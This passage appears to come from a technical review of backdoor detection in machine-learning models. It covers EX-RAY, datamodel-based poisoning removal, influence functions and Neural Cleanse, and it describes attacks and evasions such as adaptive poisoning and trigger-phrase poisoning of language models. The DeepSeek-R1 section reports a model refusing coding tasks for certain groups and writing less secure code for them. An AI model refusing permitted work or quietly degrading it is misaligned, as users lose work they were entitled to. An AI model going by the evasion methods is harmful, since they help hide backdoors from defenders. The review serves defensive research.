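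*S* = (*p* − *p*′) / √[*p*\*(1 − *p*\*)(1/*n* + 1/*n*′)].

Here *p* is the error rate on the *n* images with the property, *p*′ is the rate on the *n*′ images without it, and *p*\* is the rate on both groups together. A model's overall score is the largest *S* across all properties and classes.

One test of this method used a model trained on Functional Map of the World, a public set of over a million satellite images in about 60 classes. The properties tested were cloud cover, month, time of day and longitude zone. For military facilities, comparing images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 with all others gave a score of −14.3. Comparing longitudes from 30° to 60° east with the rest of the world gave −15.5, and the model made fewer errors inside that band.

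These scores show that the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but not that they are large. Error rates of 40% and 30% would give a score of about 1.5 with 100 images in each group and 14.8 with 10,000. The independence assumption is also questionable here, because bases in different parts of the world probably look different, and when a satellite takes a picture may depend on the place.

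The score also counts errors of any kind, whereas a trigger in the usual sense leads to a particular label. Some of the properties, such as a base's longitude, are of little use to an attacker because an attacker can't change them. Reese and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory. They developed the score to test whether models with higher scores cause more false alarms, but they have not yet run that test.

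### Telling natural triggers from planted ones

Liu and colleagues developed EX-RAY to filter out false alarms from existing scanners. In the data from TrojAI's round 2, the ABS scanner flagged 218 of 552 clean models when it searched for polygon triggers. One of these models had two classes of sign that were both blue octagons and differed only in a small symbol at the centre. ABS had found a "trigger" that resembled the symbol. (The much lower share of misjudged models that Reese and colleagues give for round 2 comes from the best detectors of several teams, on a different set of models.)

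EX-RAY assumes that a natural trigger consists of features that normally distinguish the target class from the class under attack (the victim class), while a planted trigger consists mostly of other features. After a scanner supplies a candidate trigger, EX-RAY tests which kind of features it contains in three steps.

1. It compares clean images of the victim class *V* and the target class *T* at a late layer of the network. Let *a*(*x*) be the activations for image *x*. The method searches for the smallest mask *M*₁, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 with one for each unit, that exchanges the two predictions. The network must classify the mixture *a*(*x*_T)·*M*₁ + *a*(*x*_V)·(1 − *M*₁) as *T*, and the mixture with *x*_T and *x*_V swapped as *V*.
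2. It does the same for victim images with and without the candidate trigger, which gives a second mask, *M*₂.
3. It measures how far the masks overlap. The trigger counts as natural if Σ min(*M*₁, *M*₂) > β · min(Σ*M*₁, Σ*M*₂), where β is a threshold between 0 and 1.

Suppose a layer has four units and *M*₁ is (1, 1, 0.5, 0). If *M*₂ is (1, 0.8, 0, 0), the overlap and the sum of the smaller mask are both 1.8, so the ratio is 1 and the trigger counts as natural. If *M*₂ is (0, 0, 0.2, 1), the overlap is 0.2 and the smaller mask sums to 1.2, so the ratio is 0.17, which suggests a planted trigger. Because the search for masks is partly random, a second check also counts the trigger as natural if each mask can exchange the predictions that the other was found to exchange.

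These are some of the results on TrojAI models:

| Models and trigger type | Backdoored models caught by ABS | With EX-RAY | Clean models flagged by ABS | With EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygons | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| Round 3, polygons | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| Round 4, polygons | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| Round 4, filters | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |

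Across all the data sets, EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of ABS's false alarms, but it also dismissed up to 30% of the backdoored models that ABS had caught. ABS raised many false alarms partly because Liu and colleagues let it search for large triggers, so that it would miss few planted ones. Someone who scans hundreds of mostly clean models would probably accept losing some detections to avoid most false alarms, but a 30% loss is serious for someone checking a single model for a critical system.

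EX-RAY's failures show the limits of its assumption. In one backdoored model, the planted trigger was a red polygon, and a red border was one of the main differences between the two classes of sign, so EX-RAY judged the trigger natural. In a clean model, two classes were so similar that almost any small change could turn one into the other. The trigger found in that model did not resemble either class, and EX-RAY failed to dismiss it.

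An attacker can also exploit this weakness deliberately. Liu and colleagues trained a backdoored model so that its activations for triggered images resembled those for the target class. To keep detecting the backdoor, they had to accept a higher false alarm rate on 20 clean models, which reached 65% under the strongest attack that left a working model. That attack might be noticed because it lowered the model's accuracy on clean images to 82%, compared with 89% under the weakest version.

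Even when EX-RAY works, it establishes only whether a trigger resembles the target class, which is indirect evidence of the trigger's origin. For example, hats are not typical of cats, so the method might classify a hat that triggers the label "cat" as planted even if the person who supplied the training pictures had not meant to plant a trigger.

There may still be a practical reason to separate natural triggers from planted ones, because natural triggers seem harder to remove without harming what the model has legitimately learned. In a small test, Liu and colleagues tried to remove triggers from five clean and five backdoored models by retraining them. After retraining, the smallest planted triggers they could find had grown from 19 to 97 on their measure of size, and the smallest natural ones from 25.8 to 60.2. The clean models also lost more accuracy than the backdoored ones.

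### Topic-dependent behaviour in a released language model

There is much less evidence about natural triggers in large language models. Reese and colleagues found very few studies of them, and their own experiments on the topic used models with planted triggers.

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, may be one case. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the US security company CrowdStrike describes giving the model 50 programming tasks. It varied the instructions by adding phrases irrelevant to the task, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet", for a total of 121 wordings. The model answered each task five times under each wording. A second language model then rated the security of the code. On 85 answers that a person had also rated, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

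Without any added phrase, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the instructions said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike describes this difference of about eight percentage points as an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the baseline. It also reports statistically significant increases for mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

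The Tibet figure is not strong evidence by itself. Each wording produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also came from 250 answers, a gap this large would appear by chance for one or two wordings out of 120. The similar results for several politically sensitive groups are more persuasive. Even so, the effect is far weaker than a typical planted trigger's, because the phrase made no difference to whether most answers were vulnerable.

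The change in the model's refusals was clearer. It refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, it had planned the task in detail in its reasoning before refusing. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the behaviour must come from the model itself.

CrowdStrike says it does not have enough information to determine the cause, but it considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training for that purpose may have taught the model to associate certain groups with something negative. If so, the refusals may be close to what the developer wanted, while the insecure code would be an unintended side effect. Researchers call this kind of side effect "emergent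 misalignment", in which training on one narrow behaviour changes a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks.

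## Defining a trigger as the strongest feature in the training data

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They chose this assumption because it is tied to the attack's success. Their method is for defenders who have the training data and can train new models on parts of it.

### Feature strength

Take a feature φ, such as "contains a red square", and a training set *S*. The support of the feature is the set of training examples that have it:

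Φ(*S*) = {(*x*, *y*) in *S* : φ(*x*) = 1}.

If an attacker puts a red square on 500 images and no other image has one, the support is those 500 images.

To measure how well a model does on an example, Khaddaj and colleagues use the margin, which is the network's score for the example's label minus its highest score for any other label. A positive margin means that the network predicts the label. In a dirty-label attack, a poisoned example carries the attacker's label, so a high margin on it means that the backdoor works. Write *m*(*z*; *S*′) for the margin on example *z* of a model trained on *S*′, a random subset of the training data. The output function of the feature is

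*g*(*k*) is the average of *m*(*z*; *S*′) over examples *z* in Φ(*S*) and over subsets *S*′ that contain exactly *k* examples with the feature and exclude *z*.

In words, *g*(*k*) is the average margin on an example with the feature after the model has trained on *k* other examples with it. The strength of the feature is the change in this margin from one more such example:

*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*).

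If *g*(250) is 3.00 and *g*(251) is 3.02, then *s*(250) is 0.02. A rare dog breed is a strong feature because each additional picture of it quickly improves accuracy on that breed. Grass is a weak feature because another picture with grass changes little.

To see what the curve looks like for a real trigger, the researchers put a small red square on a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed their labels to class 0. They then trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. Each half contains 250 of the 500 poisoned images on average, and usually between about 230 and 270. The researchers grouped the models by this number to estimate *g*(*k*) over that range. The margin on poisoned images rose steadily as *k* increased, while the margin on clean images stayed flat.

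### The assumption and its justification

Let *p* be the number of poisoned examples and α the fraction of the training set in each random subset, which was one half in the red-square experiment. The assumption is that, for some δ > 0,

*s*_trigger(α*p*) ≥ *s*_φ(α*p*) + δ

for every other feature φ that also has *p* examples in the training set.

Khaddaj and colleagues justify this by what an attack has to achieve. Without poisoned examples, the model should do badly on triggered inputs, so *g*(0) is low. If it were high, the model would already be vulnerable. A successful attack makes *g*(*p*) high, so by the mean value theorem the curve must be steep somewhere between 0 and *p*. The *p* steps from *g*(0) to *g*(*p*) add up to the whole rise, so at least one must be as large as the average.

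However, the theorem does not guarantee a large step at α*p*, which is the step the assumption concerns. Suppose 500 poisoned images raise the margin from −5 to 5, an average of 0.02 per image. If the first 100 images account for the whole rise, the strength at *k* = 250 is zero. The argument also does not rule out a legitimate feature with an even steeper curve.

### Estimating strength with datamodels

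Calculating *g*(*k*) directly requires a list of the examples that have the feature, which is exactly what the defender is missing. Khaddaj and colleagues get around this with datamodels, a technique that Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022. A datamodel is a linear formula that predicts a model's margin on one example *z* from the list of training examples the model saw:

*m*(*z*; *S*′) ≈ the sum of *w*_z(*i*) over all training examples *i* in *S*′.

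The weight *w*_z(*i*) estimates how much the margin on *z* rises when example *i* is in the training data. The weights come from training many models on random subsets, recording each model's margin on *z*, and fitting the formula by regression. Surprisingly, a linear formula can describe the outcome of training a neural network. This can be checked by training models on new subsets and comparing their margins with the formula's predictions. Let ε be a bound on the mean squared error of these predictions.

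The weights make it possible to estimate the strength of any feature without training more models. All the random subsets have the same size, so a subset with one more example that has the feature must have one fewer example without it. When the count goes from *k* to *k* + 1, the chance that a subset includes a given example with the feature rises from *k*/*p* to (*k* + 1)/*p*. For each of the *n* − *p* examples without the feature, the chance falls by 1/(*n* − *p*). The predicted margin on *z* therefore changes by

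(average of *w*_z(*i*) over the *p* examples with the feature) − (average of *w*_z(*i*) over the *n* − *p* examples without it).

Averaging this difference over every *z* in the support gives an estimate of *s*(α*p*). The paper's Lemma 1 bounds the error of this estimate by *C*ε^(1/2)*n*^(1/4) for some constant *C*. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, *n*^(1/4) is about 15.

By this measure, a group of examples is strong if its members raise one another's margins more than examples outside the group do. A feature can be any yes-or-no property, so every set of *p* examples is the support of some feature. The defender can therefore look for the strongest set without knowing what its members have in common. By Lemma 2, this set contains exactly the poisoned examples if δ > 2*pC*ε^(1/2)*n*^(1/4).

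That condition is very hard to meet, because a set of 499 poisoned images and one clean image also counts as a feature and is almost as strong as the trigger. The trigger's lead δ over this feature is tiny, so the datamodels would have to be extremely accurate. Khaddaj and colleagues note that one would want to consider only a restricted class of valid features, and a defender can usually tolerate a few mistakes anyway. The lemma is best read as a reason to expect the search to work, and the evidence that it does comes from experiments.

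### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Of the six training images, A and B carry the trigger. Each row lists the weights for predicting the margin on one image, and each column shows the effect of including one image in the training data. The diagonal is zero to leave out each image's effect on itself.

| Margin on | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
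| A | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The strength of the pair {A, B} is the average of two differences, one from each row. In row A, the weights inside the pair are 0 and 8, which average 4. The weights outside it are 1, 0, −1 and 0, which average 0, so the difference is 4. In row B, the inside average is 3 and the outside average is 1, so the difference is 2. The strength of the pair is therefore 3.

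The same calculation gives 1.5 for {C, D} and 0.5 for {E, F}. The other twelve pairs all have negative strength; {A, C}, for example, has strength −1. The poisoned pair is therefore the strongest.

With 50,000 images, there are far too many sets to check one by one, and the defender does not know *p*. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. A commercial solver needed several days even for a simplified version. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore use a greedy search. It starts from a random set of a given size and repeatedly swaps a member for a non-member, choosing the swap that increases the strength most. It stops when no swap increases the strength.

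In the example, a search that starts from {A, C} replaces C with B and finds the poisoned pair, {A, B}. A search that starts from {C, D} gets stuck there because replacing either element makes the pair weaker. Starting once from each of the 15 pairs, the search ends at {A, B} nine times, at {C, D} five times and at {E, F} once.

The researchers therefore combined many searches, using ten set sizes that doubled from 10 to 5,120, with 1,000 random starts for each size. Each search added 1/*k* to the score of every example in its final set, where *k* is the size of the set. In the six-image example, A and B would score 4.5 each, C and D 2.5, and E and F 0.5. The defender then removes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

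### Results on eight attacks

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the method on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, training 100,000 small image classifiers for each. Four of the attacks were dirty-label and four were clean-label. In two of the clean-label attacks (settings 5 and 6), they first altered the poisoned images to make them harder to classify, following *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. Some triggers were a fixed pattern in the corner of the image. Others consisted of three patterns, with one in each poisoned training image and all three together at test time.

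Two results in the table are given as ROC-AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example ranks above a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The accuracy columns show how often the model correctly classified images with the trigger. ISPL (Inverse Self-Paced Learning) is the defence by Jin and colleagues mentioned earlier.

| Setting | Attack and share poisoned | ROC-AUC, poisoned set known | ROC-AUC, search scores | Accuracy with trigger, no defence | After removal | After ISPL |
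|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dirty-label, 1.5% | 0.999 | 0.943 | 19.9% | 85.1% | 86.2% |
| 2 | Dirty-label, 5% | 0.609 (later 0.993) | 0.923 | 12.9% | 83.1% | 85.8% |
| 3 | Dirty-label, 1.5% | 0.980 | 0.744 | 49.6% | 84.1% | 85.6% |
| 4 | Dirty-label, 5% | 0.977 | 0.802 | 10.7% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| 5 | Clean-label, altered, 1.5% | 0.999 | 0.934 | 75.6% | 83.7% | 85.9% |
| 6 | Clean-label, altered, 5% | 0.999 | 0.932 | 41.9% | 84.8% | 86.1% |
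| 7 | Clean-label, simple, 5% | 0.970 | 0.911 | 71.7% | 84.0% | 82.3% |
| 8 | Clean-label, simple, 10% | 0.983 | 0.955 | 52.1% | 84.7% | 71.3% |

The "poisoned set known" column uses the true list of poisoned images. The researchers estimated how much these images as a group raised the margin on each training image, then checked whether the estimates were highest for the poisoned images. They present this as a test of the strongest-feature assumption, but it tests only part of that assumption. A high value means that the trigger's effect falls mainly on the images that carry it, but does not show that every other group of the same size is weaker.

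A real defender would have to rely on the scores from the search, which were less accurate in every setting and much less accurate in settings 3 and 4. The defence still worked in those two settings, perhaps because it depends only on which examples rank highest.

In setting 1, removing the highest-scoring 10% of examples and retraining raised accuracy on triggered images from 19.90% to 85.06% and cut the attack success rate from 87.9% to 0.8%. Three defences that look for outliers in the internal representations left accuracy on these images between 20% and 31%. Across all eight settings, the attack success rate after removal was between 0.8% and 3.6%. However, the attack in setting 5 succeeded only 15.7% of the time even without a defence.

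The method also lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. In setting 1, the researchers removed 5,000 images, of which at most 750 were poisoned, so at least 4,250 were clean. They would have removed just as many from an unpoisoned data set, because the method ranks examples without detecting whether an attack took place.

ISPL reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point in every setting. Its accuracy on triggered images was also one to three points higher than the strongest-feature method's in the first six settings. The strongest-feature method did better against the two simple clean-label attacks, but by a wide margin only in setting 8. These experiments show that a defence based on the assumption can work, but they don't provide a strong reason to choose it over ISPL unless the defender is worried about this kind of clean-label attack.

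### When the trigger's effect has levelled off

In setting 2, the assumption failed at first. There were 2,500 poisoned images, so each random half contained about 1,250. With that many, adding another poisoned image no longer changed the margin on triggered images, so the measured strength was essentially zero. The ROC-AUC was 0.609, not far above chance, even though the backdoor worked 96% of the time.

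Khaddaj and colleagues then trained models on random subsets of only 30% of the data, each with about 750 poisoned images. The curve was still rising at that number, and the ROC-AUC jumped to 0.993. They also raised the share of examples to remove from 10% to 20% for this setting because there were more poisoned images.

They could find and fix this problem because they knew which images they had poisoned. A defender could not calculate the ROC-AUC and might have to repeat the whole procedure with several subset sizes. Knowing the number of poisoned images would not be enough to choose the right size, because random halves worked well in Setting 4, which also had 5% poisoned images but a different trigger. An attacker might hide a trigger from this method by poisoning more images than the backdoor needs, although that would make the poisoning easier to notice in other ways.

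Language models may have a similar curve. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few and 250 were enough, so much of the rise in *g*(*k*) probably lies between those two numbers. Measurements with thousands of poisoned documents could miss this rise.

### Strong features that are not triggers

A search for the strongest feature can also pick out legitimate data. If the training set in the worked example didn't contain A and B, and C and D were its only two pictures of a rare dog breed, C and D would have the highest scores and the defender would remove them.

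Khaddaj and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that if some other feature is stronger than the attacker's trigger, that feature would itself make a more effective trigger, so a defender would have no reason to prefer the attacker's. This is convincing for natural triggers such as tennis balls, which anyone can add to a picture, but less so for a dog breed, because an attacker can't add a breed to a photograph of a lorry without changing what the photograph shows. Strength measures how much examples with a feature help the model classify one another, so the defender would have to test separately whether adding the feature to other images changes the model's predictions for them.

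The defender also has a practical reason to care about the attacker's trigger even when another feature is stronger, because the attacker knows that trigger and intends to use it.

Some backdoors may not produce a strong feature. All eight attacks in the experiments had a single target label. In *FLARE*, a paper on a defence of the same name, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) first tested the related assumption that networks learn a trigger more easily than legitimate features. They followed a CIFAR-10 classifier through its first ten passes over the training data, with a patch trigger and with a warping trigger. When all poisoned images had the same target label, the attack success rate quickly approached 100%. When the target depended on the image's original class or the poisoned images had random labels, the success rate stayed below the accuracy on clean images.

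Learning speed differs from feature strength, but the random-label attack should be a problem for both assumptions. If poisoned images have random labels, training on one more of them does not help the model predict the label of another, so their measured strength should be low.

### Cheaper estimates of influence

Each model took only about 40 seconds to train, but the 100,000 models for each setting took about a day on 16 V100 GPUs. This approach is infeasible for a large model.

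A cheaper option is the influence function, which estimates how the loss on example *z* would change if training gave slightly more weight to example *i*. The standard formula needs no retraining:

influence of *i* on *z* = −∇L(*z*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇L(*i*).

Here ∇L(*i*) is the gradient of the loss on *i*, which lists how much that loss changes with a small change in each parameter. The Hessian matrix *H* describes the curvature of the total training loss. If the gradients for *i* and *z* point in similar directions, training on *i* tends to lower the loss on *z*. The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so researchers have to approximate it or leave it out for large networks.

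These approximations can be poor. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculated the influence exactly by working backwards through every step of the training run. To test this, they deleted random 1% subsets of the training data, retrained, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. The correlation was 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

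This method is unlikely to work as a direct replacement for datamodels, for two reasons. First, one calculation gives the influence of all training examples on a single output, which is one row of the weight matrix, but the search for a strong group needs every row. Second, it measures influence with the full training set, including all *p* poisoned examples. In a case like setting 2, where the effect had levelled off with only half of them present, the influence of each poisoned example could be close to zero. Ilyas and Engstrom tested random deletions and did not look for backdoors.

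### Tests on language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied influence functions to language models with at least 810 million parameters. The first results on poisoned data were mixed. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models with about seven billion parameters on data containing triggers. They then ranked the training examples by their estimated influence on the response to a prompt with a trigger. The top example contained the right trigger 72% to 82% of the time when the data had one trigger, but only 16% to 43% of the time when it had five. The simpler method of comparing internal representations achieved 96% to 100%.

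Influence functions did worse in a later experiment by the same group. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the researchers poisoned 5% of 5,000 instruction-and-response pairs, using the letters "TY" as the trigger and changing the sentiment of the response. The fine-tuned models showed the target behaviour on over 99% of triggered prompts. The researchers then used average precision, on which a random ranking scores about 0.05, to measure how well different methods ranked the poisoned examples above the clean ones. Methods based on gradients with respect to the model's parameters scored between 0.04 and 0.11.

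Their own method scored almost exactly 1.0. It describes each example with two lists of numbers: the model's internal representation at the end of the prompt, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation at the start of the response. It then searches for training examples whose lists are similar to those of the triggered prompt.

The poisoned examples had clearly created a very effective backdoor, so the estimates that they had little influence were probably wrong. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* attributes the failure to errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged. It also raises the more basic problem that a change in parameters need not correspond to a change in behaviour. The exact calculations for Gemma-2B suggest that better estimates could avoid much of the failure.

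All of these methods start from a prompt that already triggers the backdoor, so they can trace its source but cannot discover an unknown trigger. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation because it requires examples of the bad behaviour. It compares gradients with much less computation by using only the last four blocks of the network and compressing the results. On eight H100 graphics processors, it processed 939,343 training examples in about an hour.

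They tested the method on emergent misalignment rather than backdoors. They tried to separate 6,000 examples of insecure code from 6,000 similar examples of secure code by comparing their gradients with those of harmful responses from a model trained on the insecure code. The ROC-AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model. In principle, a defender could use these compressed gradients to compare training examples with one another and search for a strong group, as with datamodels. The Qwen result is a reason to doubt that the comparisons would be accurate enough.

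Other recent defences need no triggered prompt. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) assumes that poisoned examples must have a disproportionate influence to change how a model summarises text, which is close to the strongest-feature assumption. It ranks training examples by their average influence on 1,000 clean documents, keeps the top 20% as suspects, then filters these again by meaning. Attackers ordinarily want a backdoor to have little effect on clean documents, and this ranking can miss such a backdoor.

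Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, look at each example's gradient separately. They found that poisoned examples tend to produce gradients whose size is spread more evenly over many directions, whereas a few directions dominate for clean examples. Their method takes the 16 largest singular values of the gradient matrix (the sizes of its main components), divides each by their sum to get shares *p*₁ to *p*₁₆, and calculates

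−(Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ) / log 16.

The result is close to 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally large. Computing it takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example on a model with seven billion parameters.

In 16 tests, covering four question-and-answer data sets and four attacks, this method caught every poisoned example. But on one of the data sets, 42% to 47% of the examples it flagged were clean. All the attacks had the same unusual target behaviour, which was to add an invitation to click on a malicious link. The gradients came from the network's output layer, so the method may have been responding to the odd ending of the answers as much as to the triggers. An attack with more ordinary target responses would be a better test.

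A defender without the training data can still use influence. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) start from a small set of trusted inputs that the model handles normally. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how the loss changes on each trusted input and on the input under test, for which they use the model's own prediction as the label. The loss on a clean input tends to rise and fall with the loss on trusted inputs, but the correlation is weaker for a triggered input because the backdoor relies on directions in the weights that matter little for normal behaviour.

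This method achieved a ROC-AUC of at least 0.98 on several kinds of language-model backdoor, including on models whose internal representations had been deliberately disguised. The pattern fits the datamodel results, in which poisoned images generally affected one another more than they affected clean images. But Lyons Keenan and colleagues found early evidence that their method also flags adversarial examples and inputs unlike the training data, so a weak correlation alone does not identify a trigger.

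## Experiments that look for triggers in a classifier's outputs

A defender who has only the finished model can still measure influence, by changing its inputs and recording how its predictions respond.

### Why a working trigger must have influence

The argument follows almost directly from the definition of a successful attack. A trigger's influence is how much more often it makes the network predict the target label *t* for inputs from other classes:

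Pr[*f*(τ(*x*)) = *t* | *y* ≠ *t*] − Pr[*f*(*x*) = *t* | *y* ≠ *t*].

The first term is the attack success rate. If it is 90% and the network misclassifies 1% of clean inputs as *t*, the influence is 89 percentage points. An attacker can't make the influence small without making the attack fail.

In *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a defence on this idea for graph neural networks, which classify each node in a graph from its own features and those of its neighbours. In a citation network, for example, each node is a paper and its label is the paper's subject. The attacker attaches a few extra nodes to a paper to change its predicted subject, and these nodes must outweigh the evidence from the paper itself and its real neighbours.

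To measure a node's influence, the researchers hide its features, run the classifier again and compare the predictions for the nodes next to it. If *p*ⱼ and *q*ⱼ are the predicted probabilities for neighbour *j* before and after, then

influence of node *i* = average over its neighbours *j* of [KL(*p*ⱼ‖*q*ⱼ) + JS(*p*ⱼ‖*q*ⱼ)].

KL and JS are two standard measures of how far apart two probability distributions are, and both are zero if nothing changes.

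Hiding one node at a time can miss a trigger made of several nodes, because the remaining ones may still produce the target label. The researchers added a second score, which is high when another network can easily reconstruct a node's features from its surroundings. Across four attacks on four data sets, they used the two scores together to find 91.2% of the trigger nodes on average, and 98.6% of the nodes they flagged were trigger nodes. Retraining the classifier to undo the link between the flagged nodes and the target label reduced the average attack success rate from 85.0% to 0.55%. On graphs without an attack, the method flagged at most 0.011% of nodes on average.

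The influence score did much worse by itself. On OGB-arxiv, a large citation network, it found 89% of the trigger nodes for one attack and none for the other three. The individual parts of a trigger need not have a large influence, even though the trigger as a whole must.

For images, the defender doesn't know which pixels to hide. They can search for a small change that has a large effect on the classifier's predictions, or disturb a suspicious image and check whether something in it keeps the prediction from changing.

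### Trigger inversion

The best-known search method comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*. It requires the model's weights and some correctly labelled clean images. A candidate trigger has two parts: a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask *m*, which gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. The mask controls how far the pattern replaces the image. For the pixel in row *i* and column *j*, the new colour is

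*x*′ᵢⱼ = (1 − *m*ᵢⱼ)·*x*ᵢⱼ + *m*ᵢⱼ·Δᵢⱼ.

For the yellow square on a stop sign, the mask would be 1 inside the square and 0 everywhere else. Write *A*(*x*, *m*, Δ) for the altered image. For each label *t*, the method looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

L(*f*(*A*(*x*, *m*, Δ)), *t*) + λ·Σ*m*ᵢⱼ

over the clean images. The first term is small when the model gives the altered images the label *t*, and the second is small when the mask covers little of the image. The number λ sets the balance between them, and the algorithm adjusts it so that more than 99% of the images get the label *t*. The search works like training, except that it adjusts the mask and pattern and leaves the model's weights alone.

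There is a solution for almost any label, because covering the whole image with a picture of a lorry will make most classifiers answer "lorry". The sign of a backdoor is a label that needs a much smaller mask than the others. The outlier test has four steps:

1. Find the median of the mask sizes.
2. Find each size's distance from the median, and take the median of these distances. This is the median absolute deviation, or MAD.
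3. Divide each distance by 1.4826 × MAD to get an anomaly index. The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes follow a bell curve.
4. Flag any label whose mask is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2.

Suppose a classifier has ten labels and the search gives these invented mask sizes, in pixels:

| Label | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
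|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 62 | 70 | 58 | 75 | 66 | 14 | 81 | 68 | 55 | 73 |

The median is 67 and the MAD is 7, so the divisor is about 10.4. Label 5 has an index of 53/10.4 = 5.1, and the method flags it. Label 8 has the next smallest mask, but its index is only 1.2.

In the original experiments, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and all the matching clean models were below 2. In four of the six, the trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image, and the search found a similar pattern in the same place. In the other two, the attackers had designed a larger trigger to activate particular units in the network. For these models, the search found patterns six to eleven times smaller than the real trigger and in a different part of the image. Inversion can therefore show that a label is suspiciously easy to reach even when it doesn't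 recover the attacker's trigger.

The test also depends on most labels being clean, since the median has to represent a clean label. Wang and colleagues could detect backdoors when up to three of ten digits had one, but detection became very difficult when more than eight of 43 road signs did. The search still found the right triggers in these models, so a person looking at the triggers might have become suspicious.

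### Triggers that break the size assumption

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that this search amounts to looking for the smallest adversarial patch for each label. Clean models have such patches too, so the method works only if those patches are large compared with planted triggers. The papers on these detectors had not stated this assumption.

In the example, if label 5 had a mask of 50 instead of 14, its index would be 1.6 and the backdoor would go undetected. Wang and colleagues missed backdoors in this way with road signs when the trigger square was more than 14 pixels wide in an image 32 pixels wide, or about 19% of the area. In a face recogniser with 1,283 labels, they could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image. They explain that clean labels need larger changes when a model has more labels to tell apart.

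Filters that change the whole image are a more serious problem. A sepia filter calculates each new colour from the old one, but Neural Cleanse applies the same pattern to every image. Its closest approximation might be to blend 30% brown into every pixel. In a 32-by-32 image, that mask would have a size of 0.3 × 1,024, or about 307, so the label would look unusually hard to reach.

Natural triggers cause the opposite error, a false alarm. If the model in the example were clean but label 5 had a natural trigger with a mask of 40, the index would be 2.6 and the method would flag the model. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse, applied to CIFAR-10, once produced a shape resembling an aeroplane that made the model predict "airplane", although nobody had poisoned that class. The search also sometimes got stuck on a poor solution and missed even the small patches it was designed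 to find. The paper proposes a calibrated version of the search to address both problems.

Later methods widened the search to more kinds of trigger. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues attribute the failure to find style-changing triggers to constraints that apply only to the input, such as a limit on size, and propose constraining the model's internal representations as well. Tao and colleagues instead searched separately for each form of trigger. A wider search can find more kinds of planted trigger, but it also finds more natural ones and takes longer. Reese and colleagues consider inversion arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI programme, but computing time was already its main drawback there.

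Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, re-tested Neural Cleanse alongside two newer detectors, including Unicorn, which uses both the input and the internal representations. The detectors caught successful patch attacks on several network designs, but successful attacks with Narcissus, the clean-label method mentioned earlier, evaded them. The researchers ran every defence with its default settings and think this probably made some look worse than they are. But a defender who doesn't know the attack would have little basis for choosing better settings.

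### Mixing an image with other images

Inversion examines a model before anyone uses it. A different kind of test checks each input as it arrives. In the method of Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, the defender superimposes other pictures on the input and sees whether the model still gives a confident answer. It works as follows:

1. Blend the suspicious image with each of *N* randomly chosen clean images. The main experiments used *N* = 100.
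2. Run the model on every blend and record the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … that it gives to the classes.
3. Calculate the entropy of each prediction, −Σ*p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, and average over the *N* blends.
4. Flag the image if the average is below a threshold.

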